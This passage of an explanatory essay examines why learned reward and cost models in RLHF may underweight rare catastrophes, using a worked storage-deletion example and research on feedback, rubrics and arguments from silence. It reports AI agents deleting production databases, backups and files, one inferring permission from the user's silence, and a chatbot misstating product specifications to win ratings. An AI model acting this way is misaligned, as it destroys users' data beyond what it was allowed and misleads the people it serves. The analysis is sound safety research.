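# Rare Catastrophes in Natural-Language Feedback and Learned Cost Models

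## Rare catastrophes, language feedback and learned cost models

AI developers usually train a system on judgments of its behaviour rather than write out everything that counts as good or bad. They collect these judgments from people or other AI models, train a separate network to predict them, and use that network's scores to train the system. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It lets developers train for qualities that nobody can put into a formula, such as tact, but it also makes the trained system depend on what the judges happened to look at and comment on.

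The method may handle rare catastrophes poorly. These are outcomes so harmful that, despite their very low probability, they can account for most of an action's expected loss. People who rank or critique an AI system's work mostly see jobs that went normally, and they may never mention an outcome that none of them has encountered. A network trained on their remarks may then give that outcome almost no weight, and a system trained on the network's scores may take actions that risk it. Each of these steps is uncertain and needs its own evidence.

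### Reward models and cost models

A reward model is a network trained on human or AI judgments to score how good an output or action is. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure for language models, in which crowdworkers compare pairs of texts, developers fit the reward model to the pooled comparisons, and an optimiser then adjusts the language model so that its texts score higher. They regard the reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of what people value.

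A cost model is a network of the same sort that scores how harmful an output or action is. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained both a reward model and a cost model. Their crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question was how to become a serial killer, for example, a full and well-organised answer might rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked every answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe marks. The language model then learned to maximise reward while keeping its average cost under a limit.

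### Language feedback

Judges can also give feedback in words, including critiques, comments, warnings, written constraints (which some methods turn directly into costs) and rubrics. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria against which a judge grades an output. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) sort what people say to a learner, such as a household robot, into three forms. Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", assesses what the robot just did. Imperative feedback, such as "You should have gone to the living room", names a better action. Descriptive feedback, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", states a preference that holds beyond the occasion. In a game in which 104 people taught 104 others by chat message, 63% of episodes contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative.

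The form of language feedback matters for rare harms. The method of Sumers and colleagues applies praise to every feature of the behaviour it follows, so "good job" after a risky action that happened to end well counts in favour of the risk. A person can use a descriptive remark, such as "never delete the only copy", to warn about a harm that has not occurred.

Some methods combine verbal feedback with comparisons. In a driving task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a person compares two clips and names the most serious reason for the choice. A crash in either clip determines the label, regardless of what else the clips show. The designers rank the reasons by severity in advance, so the ranking covers only the harms they listed.

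### From comparisons to scores

A comparison contains no number, and developers need a rule for turning many comparisons into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a judge prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring $A$, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The same formula applies to a cost model, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred".

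The formula uses only the difference between the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes no predicted choice, so the zero point is arbitrary. The textbook adds that scores for outputs unlike any in the data are extrapolations that the data do not determine.

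### Expected cost and the storage example

The expected cost of an action is the sum, over everything that could happen, of probability times severity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(a)] = \sum_i p_i(a)\, s_i .$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the probability of outcome $i$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $s_i$ is the outcome's severity, or how bad it would be. The idea dates back to at least 1662, when the *Port-Royal Logic*, quoted by Lambert and colleagues, advised anyone trying to avoid an evil to consider its probability as well as the evil itself.

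Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, clears a company's cloud storage. For each job, it can delete old files directly or archive them first. Deleting directly saves 5 units per job, but once in 50,000 jobs it destroys the only copy of customer records, a loss of 1,000,000 units. Archiving removes that danger. The expected loss from direct deletion is 1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20 units per job, which exceeds the saving of 5, so archiving is better by an average of 15 units per job.

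Reviewers would have trouble seeing this from the jobs themselves. If the jobs are independent, the chance that 10,000 of them contain no destroyed records is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

A team that reviews 10,000 direct deletions therefore has about an 82% chance of finding 50,000 units saved and nothing lost. It would have to review almost 35,000 deletions to have an even chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

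An agent can choose correctly even if its cost model does not have the exact severity. Direct deletion looks better than archiving only when the model's estimate of the loss, divided by 50,000, is below 5, which means an estimate below 250,000 units. The model can therefore understate the loss by a factor of almost four and the agent will still archive, but if the understatement is larger, the agent deletes directly on every job.

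The figures are invented, but accidents like this do happen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a plain instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that in April 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with one call to the cloud provider. The call also deleted the newer backups, because they were stored on the same volume as the live data. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that in July three developers complained that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files or live data; one of them recovered from backups. These reports show that such losses are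 possible but not how often they happen, since nobody has counted the comparable jobs that ended well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the absolute rates of such overreach in internal coding work as low.

### The claim in four premises

The argument for worrying about rare catastrophes has four premises. The last refers to a policy, which in reinforcement learning means the trained system's way of choosing actions.

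1. Feedback rarely mentions outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad.
2. The learning method, or the people who design it, take silence about an outcome as a sign that the outcome is harmless.
3. Training gives little or no weight to outcomes that the data leave out or label only coarsely.
4. The resulting policy acts on that low price.

The storage arithmetic only partly supports the premise about mentions. It shows that reviewers will seldom *see* the catastrophe, but they may still think of it. Anyone who has worked with databases can write "check that there is a backup" without ever having lost a database.

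Some learning methods also draw inferences from what teachers leave unsaid. Sumers and colleagues built a learner on the assumption that features teachers don't mention are irrelevant to the decision. After each message, it lowered the weight of every feature the message had left out. Paired with live human teachers, it reached 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for a version that used only the messages' explicit content and 44.3% for human learners. The assumption therefore helped in a game with a handful of visible shapes and colours. If an unmentioned feature were harmful, lowering its weight would even err towards caution. But the assumption fails when teachers omit something because they never thought of it.

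OpenAI describes a related habit in a finished system, GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended in coding work to assume that actions were allowed unless the user had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. The company attributes this to permissive reading of instructions and overeagerness to finish the task. It does not trace the habit to a cost model, so the case shows a system inferring permission from silence but not where that inference came from.

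When judges split evenly between two outputs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both the same score, even though the judges may have missed a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference in value by an attention factor before it enters the formula, and adding a term for habit and presentation. If attention is near zero and habit and presentation have no effect, judges split almost evenly however large the difference is. The number of labels needed to find out which output is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels. A reviewer comparing two tidy storage logs, one from a job that archived data and one from a job that deleted it, is in about this position.

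Robotics supplies some evidence that training works badly when failures are missing from the data. *Position* (2026), a position paper, argues that reward models for robots need far more data on bad behaviour. When three current models scored videos of real robots failing, their scores kept rising during the frames that showed the failure. The models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but were close to chance on more complex ones. These were ordinary failures, and models that miss them would probably do no better with a failure that occurs once in 50,000 jobs, though nobody tested that.

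However, a cost model that receives little training signal about rare harms won't necessarily underestimate them. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a reward model that respond to rare situations receive little signal and therefore produce overconfident and inconsistent scores. An inconsistent cost model will overestimate some unfamiliar harms and underestimate others. The argument about catastrophes depends on underestimates, and optimisation may well find them, because a policy optimised for high scores tends towards actions whose harm the model underestimates.

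Whether a policy can carry out an action that training penalized only lightly also depends on the systems around it. Jacobs recounts that the founder of PocketOS blamed the cloud provider's interface more than the agent, because one call could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. An interface that requires a person's approval can stop a deletion even when the agent's training has made it seem harmless.

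### Absence, underpricing and misjudged odds

Discussions of the problem often run together three failures that call for different repairs.

A harm can be absent from the training data. For example, there may be no storage job that ends in destroyed records and no comment that mentions the possibility. The cost model will still score such a case if given one, but the score will be pure extrapolation.

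A cost model can underestimate a harm even when its training data include examples of it. Suppose the data include several destroyed databases, each marked "unsafe", and the model estimates the cost at 100,000 units instead of 1,000,000. Coarse labels make this error easy to make. The monitor that OpenAI ran on its internal coding work grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as unapproved deletion of cloud data. Level 4 covers conduct that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, so it depends on intent rather than damage. The loss of a week's drafts and the loss of a company's only customer records could therefore both be graded level 3. That may be adequate for monitoring, but a cost model trained on such grades would have to learn from some other source how much worse the second loss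 is.

Finally, the agent can estimate the severity correctly but get the probability wrong. If it estimates the loss at the full 1,000,000 units but thinks it happens once in 500,000 jobs, the expected loss is only 2 units, and the agent chooses deletion. It makes the same choice whenever its estimated probability is below one in 200,000.

| Case | Price of the loss | Chance per job | Expected loss | Choice |
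|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Archive |
| Harm absent, price extrapolated to zero | 0 | 1 in 50,000 | 0 | Delete |
| Harm priced too low | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 | Delete |
| Probability misjudged | 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | Delete |

Someone who watches only the agent's choices cannot tell these failures apart. The cost score may not distinguish them either, because many cost models score an action directly, combining severity and probability in a single number. Better information about the value of customer records would correct the undervaluation but not the misjudged probability.

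Judges can also introduce confusion between how likely an outcome is and how bad it is. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding in behavioural economics that people give rare bad events more weight than their probability warrants. It models this with the function $w(p) = \exp(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma})$. With $\gamma = 0.61$, the value for one of the paper's simulated users, a chance of one in 50,000 gets a weight of about 0.014, roughly 700 times the true probability. A learner that assumes people weigh probabilities correctly may mistake the resulting caution for a greater dislike of the outcome, so the learned cost may be too high.

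Tung and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. A learner that modelled how users distort probabilities chose better actions than a simpler learner when the simulated users did distort them, but did worse when the users weighed probabilities correctly. No human judges took part. The simulation drew only 50 possible futures for each action, so an accident with a chance of one in 50,000 would have appeared in the samples for about one action in a thousand.

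## Why people's feedback leaves out rare catastrophes

The first premise is that feedback rarely mentions outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad. Reviewers can omit such an outcome for different reasons, and evidence for one reason is not evidence for the others.

### Five causes of silence

The storage agent can illustrate each cause.

1. The event never occurred in the jobs that people reviewed. Suppose 50 reviewers each read the logs of 200 direct deletions. Any one of them has about a 0.4% chance of meeting a job that destroyed customer records. Even if one of the 10,000 jobs did go wrong, the other 49 reviewers have nothing to report.
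2. The consequences came after the reviewer had given feedback. The agent deletes a folder in March, a reviewer approves the log the same day, and in June an auditor asks for the records that were in the folder.
3. The danger was hard to notice. One line in a log of several hundred deletes a folder with a dull name like "old exports", which happens to hold the only copy of the records. This is the case that Xing's attention factor describes.
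4. The danger seemed too obvious to state. A database administrator who reviews the agent's work does not write "never delete the only copy of customer records", because any colleague would know that.
5. Nobody asked. The review form has boxes for speed, tidiness and the clarity of the agent's summary, but none for what could have gone wrong.

All five leave no comment in the training data, but they differ in what the reviewer knows. The administrator who finds the danger too obvious to mention would call it very serious if asked, whereas a reviewer who has only seen uneventful jobs may never have thought of it. They also have different remedies. A longer wait before the review would expose the loss that the auditor discovers in June, but it would not help the reviewer whose 200 jobs all went well.

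### Consequences that arrive after the rating

Delay has the clearest experimental evidence of the five. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers of an online shop. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Usually, a judge compares two such conversations as soon as they end. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens next, such as whether the television the customer bought has the resolution they needed. The judge then compares the conversations with that knowledge.

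The two procedures differ in whose beliefs about the world enter the judgment. Let $s$ be the true state of affairs after the conversation and $U(s)$ how well things turn out for the customer. In simplified form, the procedures reward

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the judge believes after the conversation and $w$ is what the simulator predicts. A chatbot can raise the first quantity by making the judge too optimistic. It cannot raise the second that way if the simulator never sees what the chatbot said. Even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead.

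Another language model judged the conversations during training, making 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. When it judged them immediately, satisfaction ratings rose as training went on, but the simulated customers' actual results got worse. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the products met the requirement.

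Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which served as a measure of regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
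|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgments with simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so their immediate ratings barely reflected a problem that most of the first chatbot's customers later regretted.

These were common disappointments, though. A simulator that drew outcomes at their true odds would show destroyed records after only one direct deletion in 50,000, so a training set of 10,000 comparisons would probably contain no such case. Hindsight could even reinforce the wrong lesson, because a judge who has seen the deletion turn out well has more reason to approve of it than one who is still guessing.

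### Learning about rare events from experience

A reviewer who does meet a rare loss may still give it too little weight. In decisions from experience, where people learn the odds of a gamble by watching its outcomes, they tend to choose as if rare events deserved less weight than their probability warrants. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* by Hertwig and colleagues (2004) is a standard reference. People who read a description of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, and Tung and colleagues build this overweighting into their model. The same reviewer might therefore give too much weight to a stated one-in-50,000 chance of losing all customer records, but too little to that chance after months of reading uneventful logs.

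Small samples can produce part of this effect. Someone who watches ten rounds of a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 35% chance of seeing no loss. But the effect also appears when people have seen the rare event many times.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and language models choose between two options for 100 rounds. The safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gained 1 point in 90% of rounds and lost 10 points in the others, an average loss of 0.1 points per round. Players saw the results of both options after each round, so they would have seen the 10-point loss about ten times. People chose the risky option 71% of the time. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history.

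In a second task, the risky option usually lost 1 point and occasionally gained 10, which made it the better choice on average. People chose it only 28% of the time, and the models chose it 14% to 49% of the time. A preference for risk would therefore not explain the choices in the first task. In both tasks, people and models chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight.

The models showed the same result as people but reacted differently after a large loss. They avoided the risky option immediately afterward and had mostly gone back to it a round later. People were least sensitive to the loss three rounds after it, then grew more cautious again. An AI judge that behaved like the models would react to a destroyed database in the last job it read, but hardly at all to one a few jobs earlier.

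Newer models may not have this habit. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, either stating the odds or listing 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, usually chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff in both formats, while conversational models chose very differently depending on the format.

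Ge and colleagues also fitted a number to each group's choices to describe how the group treats small probabilities. A value of 1 means no distortion, a higher value means underweighting, and a lower value means overweighting. When the researchers listed past payoffs, the fitted value was 0.99 to 1.00 for the leading reasoning models, 0.72 to 0.98 for the leading conversational models, and 0.92 for people. None of these values indicates underweighting. Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact figures because their choice model can fit the same data in several ways.

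The designs differ enough to explain the disagreement. Horowitz and Plonsky's players chose repeatedly and learned as they went, whereas Ge and colleagues' subjects read a complete record and chose once. An AI judge that grades a finished log is closer to the second situation. We can conclude that some older models underweighted rare losses in repeated play, but not that AI judges in general do.

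Weighting rare events correctly also doesn't help when the event is missing from the record. Only about one in 500 lists of 100 direct deletions would include a destroyed database, so a rational reader of any of the others would find no loss to weigh. Besides, these experiments measured choices rather than remarks, and a person may well mention a danger and then take the gamble anyway.

### The obvious and the unasked

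People also leave out things they know. Text researchers call this reporting bias, a systematic gap between what is true or common and what people write down. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied it in the captions that developers use to train models on images. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium writes that they are at the game, but not how many people are in the picture. Kamath and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, under which cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

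They then had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used caption collection, 2% of the captions contained a negation (a statement that something is absent or not the case) and 2% said something about what came before or after the scene. With instructions to include both, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. COCO's instructions forbid describing the past or future, which partly explains the low figure for time, but they don't forbid negation.

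Asking people for one kind of information did not lead them to include another. When told to give the number and position of objects, people included counts in 43% of captions and mentioned time in 1%. Requiring them to write more did not help much either, because they added more of what they already tended to mention.

A useful comment on the storage agent would need a negation ("there is no other copy") and a remark about what comes next ("after this job runs, the records will be gone"). The caption writers left out both kinds of statement. Captions of harmless photographs are very different from safety reviews, but the experiment makes it plausible that a reviewer can know both facts without writing down either. It also suggests that a form with a question about privacy will not prompt remarks about backups.

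Switching to AI judges does not by itself solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues found few negations or remarks about time in training data written largely by GPT-4. Larger image models trained on more captions did not make up for the missing information either. Some feedback schemes do ask about severe harm. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* worked through a checklist of harms, so if their feedback left out a harm on that list, it was not because nobody asked about it.

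### What rubrics contain

People who write rubrics decide what to reward and penalise before seeing the output, so a rubric is a natural place to list a catastrophe that no reviewer has met. But they seem to use rubrics mainly to reward answers for what they include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. By weight, 90.2% of the criteria rewarded an answer for containing something, and 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

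These percentages show that rubric authors put little weight on what an answer should avoid, but not how often they mention severe harm. The criteria that reward content include safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which alone make up 8.4% of the weight. A criterion that gave the storage agent points for warning about a missing backup would also count as rewarding content. The 8.6% covers ordinary factual mistakes as well as dangerous ones.

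A criterion about safety does not guarantee safer answers either. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on such rubrics, the share of disclaimer criteria it satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. But judges who compared the answers without a rubric rated the trained model's safety slightly lower than before, at 5.61 instead of 5.76 on a seven-point scale.

Penalties also have a limit, because negative criteria name only the errors that their author anticipated. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in rubrics written by a language model. They collected 12,147 cases from training in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring answer when a judge compared the two without the rubric. In a third of these cases, the top-scoring answer contained wrong or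 unsafe content that no criterion penalised. One such answer, a report on entering a new market, treated the whole market as the firm's own revenue and recommended immediate entry. It scored 0.68, and the better report scored 0.32.

That third is a share of suspected failures, not of all rubrics. Another language model sorted the cases and classified the rubric's ranking as defensible in 17% of them. A model also wrote the rubrics, but a human author is no more able to penalise an error that nobody has imagined. The errors in this collection were also frequent enough to appear during training, where developers could find them and add a criterion. Developers may never get that chance with an error that occurs once in 50,000 jobs.

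Even when rubric writers list a serious harm, they can assign it too few points. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a language model's simulation of a panel voting on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the rubrics, the criteria that the simulated panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. Either the experts or the model could be wrong in these cases.

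### Why disasters fill the news but may be missing from feedback

General text has the opposite bias. Writers report disasters and crimes far out of proportion to how often they happen, and they rarely mention ordinary events. Gordon and Van Durme described this in 2013, and Kamath and colleagues repeat the well-known example that the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that language models of the time tended to overestimate how plausible very rare actions and outcomes were.

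This is a serious objection to the first premise, at least where AI models give the feedback. Language models are trained on a great deal of general text, including accounts of wiped databases. The news covered the deletion at PocketOS but not the many uneventful storage jobs of the same month. An AI judge trained on such text might mention lost backups without prompting, perhaps more often than the risk deserves.

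Knowing that a disaster can happen is different from knowing how often it does. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave possible events a higher probability than impossible ones (a teacher buying a laptop versus a laptop buying a teacher). They were less reliable at separating likely events from unlikely ones (a nanny tutoring a boy versus a boy tutoring a nanny). This fits the idea that text is a better guide to what can happen than to how often it happens, though the newest of these models dates from 2023 and later ones may do better.

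A collection of news and a collection of feedback can have opposite biases because different people choose which events go into them. Let $p$ be the probability that a storage job ends in catastrophe, $q_c$ the chance that someone writes about a catastrophic job, and $q_o$ the chance that someone writes about an ordinary one. The share of written accounts that concern a catastrophe is then

$$\frac{p\,q_c}{p\,q_c + (1-p)\,q_o}.$$

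Suppose journalists cover half of all destroyed databases and one uneventful job in a million. If one storage job in 50,000 destroys a database ($p$ = 1/50,000), about 91% of their articles on storage jobs concern a catastrophe. A developer collecting feedback draws jobs at random and has a reviewer comment on each one drawn, so the expected share of comments that concern a catastrophe is only $p$, or one in 50,000. The figures are invented, but they show how catastrophes can dominate news coverage and be nearly absent from a developer's feedback.

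Grice's maxims give another reason to expect feedback to leave out rare catastrophes. A newspaper reader wants to know what was unusual about the day, so the reporter leaves out what went as expected. Similarly, a developer who asks how well the agent did a particular job wants an assessment of that job. If it went well, a helpful reviewer says so and does not describe a disaster that didn't happen.

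Developers can collect more feedback about severe harms by deliberately choosing dangerous cases. *Safe RLHF* included questions such as how to become a serial killer, and severe harms will be common in any dataset built from such questions. But a reviewer can see those harms in the question or the answer. The log of a direct deletion looks the same whether or not another copy of the records exists, so a reviewer has to think, unprompted, that the only copy may be gone.

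To measure directly how often feedback mentions rare catastrophes, someone would have to take a large set of critiques of an agent's work, identify the actions that carried a small chance of a severe loss, and count how many critiques named that loss. None of these studies did so, and it is unclear whether anyone has. For now, the claim that feedback leaves out rare catastrophes is based on the arithmetic of sampling and on results from related tasks, namely shopping advice, gambles, photo captions and rubrics for written answers.

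## What can be inferred when nobody mentions a harm

The second premise is that the learning method, or the people who design it, treat silence about an outcome as a sign that the outcome is harmless. Sometimes that inference is sound. If a gas engineer inspects a house and mentions no leak, the house probably has none. A decorator's silence after a day in the same house is much weaker evidence, because a decorator could easily miss a leak. The strength of the inference depends on the mention rate, which is the probability that the person would have mentioned the harm if it were a real danger.

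### The argument from silence

Textbooks often list "nobody has shown that it is dangerous, so it is safe" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions are legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what makes them weak or strong. Let $D$ mean that an action is dangerous, $m$ the mention rate, and $f$ the chance that a judge names the harm even though the action is safe. Then

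$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{not } D \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{1-m}{1-f}.$$

Silence counts against the harm only if $m$ is larger than $f$, and it counts heavily only if $m$ is close to 1.

In the storage example, one direct deletion in 50,000 destroys customer records. Suppose this figure has two parts. In 2% of jobs the agent deletes from a folder that has no other copy, and one in 1,000 of these dangerous jobs destroys customer records. A judge reads the agent's plan for a job and says nothing about copies. If judges never raise false alarms ($f = 0$) and the mention rate is 90%, the probability that the job is dangerous falls from 2% to

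$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98} \approx 0.2\%.$$

With a mention rate of 5%, the same calculation gives 1.9%, so the judge's silence has changed almost nothing.

More judges help if they are independent. If each has a 95% chance of missing a real danger, the chance that 20 independent judges would all miss it is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and their silence lowers the probability that the danger is real to 0.7%. But if they share one blind spot, so that either all of them would mention the danger or none would, silence from 20 judges is no more evidence of safety than silence from one.

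Direct deletion saves 5 units, but in a dangerous job it has a one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 units, which is an average loss of 1,000. The agent should therefore delete directly only if the probability that the job is dangerous is below 0.5%.

| Who stayed silent | Probability of danger | Expected loss from direct deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked yet | 2% | 20 |
| One judge, mention rate 90% | 0.2% | 2 |
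| One judge, mention rate 5% | 1.9% | 19 |
| 20 independent judges, 5% each | 0.7% | 7 |
| 20 judges with one blind spot, 5% | 1.9% | 19 |

Only the attentive judge's silence justifies direct deletion. For one judge's silence to be enough, that judge must have a mention rate above 75%. At a rate of 5%, 28 independent judges would all have to stay silent.

Most real panels probably fall somewhere between full independence and a single shared blind spot. If there is a 50% chance that nobody in the pool of judges would ever think of the harm, the probability of the harm can't fall much below 1%, no matter how many judges fail to mention it. Several AI judges built from the same model may come close to sharing a single blind spot.

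False alarms also make silence weaker evidence that a harm is absent. An AI judge trained on many stories about lost data might warn about backups in half of all reviews, whether or not a backup exists. Its mention rate and false alarm rate would both be 50%, so its silence would give no evidence about whether a backup exists.

### Where a mention rate comes from

Historians face the same problem when an ancient author fails to mention something. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies a method by the philosopher Timothy McGrew, which approximates the mention rate by multiplying three probabilities: that the author noticed the fact, that he recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record survived if he made one. In these examples, the claimed fact starts with an even chance of being false. If each of the three probabilities is 90%, the mention rate is 73%, and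 silence raises the chance that the claim is false to 79%. If each is 67%, the mention rate is only 30%, and silence raises that chance to 59%.

A reviewer's mention rate can fall quickly because it is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a reviewer has a 25% chance of noticing that a folder has no other copy, a 40% chance of writing it down, and a 50% chance that the comment reaches the training data. The mention rate is then 5%. The last factor is easy to overlook, but developers who keep only the reviewer's choice between two logs discard any warning written beside it. Even if every reviewer noticed the danger, the mention rate would rise only to 20%, and one reviewer's silence would lower the probability of danger only from 2% to 1.6%.

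Silence is even weaker evidence when it comes second-hand. Milstead examines a Victorian argument that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospel of John, because the historian Eusebius, who had read Papias, reports no mention of it. For a mention to reach us, both men must have noticed the relevant fact, both must have recorded it, and both records must have survived. If each of these six conditions has a 60% chance, a mention has less than a 5% chance of reaching us. A developer relies on a similar chain if they ask a language model to condense reviewers' comments into a rubric, then treat a harm's absence from the rubric as evidence that reviewers saw none.

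Archaeologists, by contrast, often draw firm conclusions from finding nothing. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) gives two reasons: people leave behind many distinctive objects, and many of these, such as stone tools and pottery, survive for a very long time. A thorough dig where people once lived is therefore likely to find something. Suppose excavators have an 80% chance of detecting traces of settlement if a site has any, and an uninhabited site has a 10% chance of containing a stray trace, which is equally detectable. Then an empty dig is 4.6 times as likely at an uninhabited site as at an inhabited one. If people only walk over the surface, with a 20% chance of detection, the ratio is about 1.2. For a rare fossil, with a 10% chance of detection, it is 1.1. A reviewer told by the developer to check for other copies is like the excavator, while one who writes general comments on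 a log is closer to the person walking over the surface.

Wallach also warns that such conclusions are local. The lack of older finds at many sites in the Americas long supported the view that people first arrived about 13,500 years ago, but discoveries at other sites have strongly challenged it. Similarly, thousands of comments that mention no harm from jobs that cleared office documents provide little evidence about whether jobs that touch databases are safe.

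### How people interpret silence

People seem to give an absence more weight when it is more surprising. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) describes two experiments in which people judged whether an event that had not appeared was impossible or just hadn't happened yet. Their judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model that weighs absences this way.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, studied the silence of a person with something to hide. They had 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Readers took the silence as a bad sign for the reforms. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance, and when the question was asked in parliament, where lying was illegal,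 rather than in the street. A Bayesian model that gives less weight to silence from a less expert source, who may not know the answer, explained 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight scenarios.

Faint praise can raise the probability of bad news, as silence did in that experiment. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain that weak positive information sometimes lowers people's opinion of someone because they notice that the information they most needed is missing. If a developer asks a database administrator whether a job is safe to repeat and the administrator praises only the formatting of the log, the developer has reason to worry. A learning method that counts every unmentioned harm as less likely would move its estimate in the wrong direction here.

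The participants in Young and colleagues' study knew what position the politician held, but developers may know much less about what their reviewers would have noticed. *Inference about absence* uses the example of durian, a pungent fruit. Someone who smells no durian in a shop can conclude that there is none only if they know that they would smell it if it were there. To draw a similar conclusion when reviewers of AI agents don't mention a harm, developers would need to have measured how often reviewers mention that kind of harm when it occurs.

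### What a cooperative speaker leaves out

Some learning methods infer a mention rate from a theory of the speaker. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, imagine a guide who teaches a beginner to pick mushrooms. The guide knows the value of every feature, such as a colour or spots, and chooses the remark that will lead the beginner to the best picks. The usefulness of a remark $u$ is

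$$U(u) = U_{\text{present}}(u) + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}(u),$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected value of the beginner's next pick from the patch in front of them, $U_{\text{future}}$ is the expected value of a pick from a patch that neither has seen, and $H$ is the guide's horizon, the number of picks the guide is thinking about. In simulations, guides with a short horizon often told the beginner which mushroom to pick. Guides with a horizon above 2 used only descriptions, such as "blue ones are bad".

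A listener can run this reasoning backwards and ask which values would have led the guide to choose this remark:

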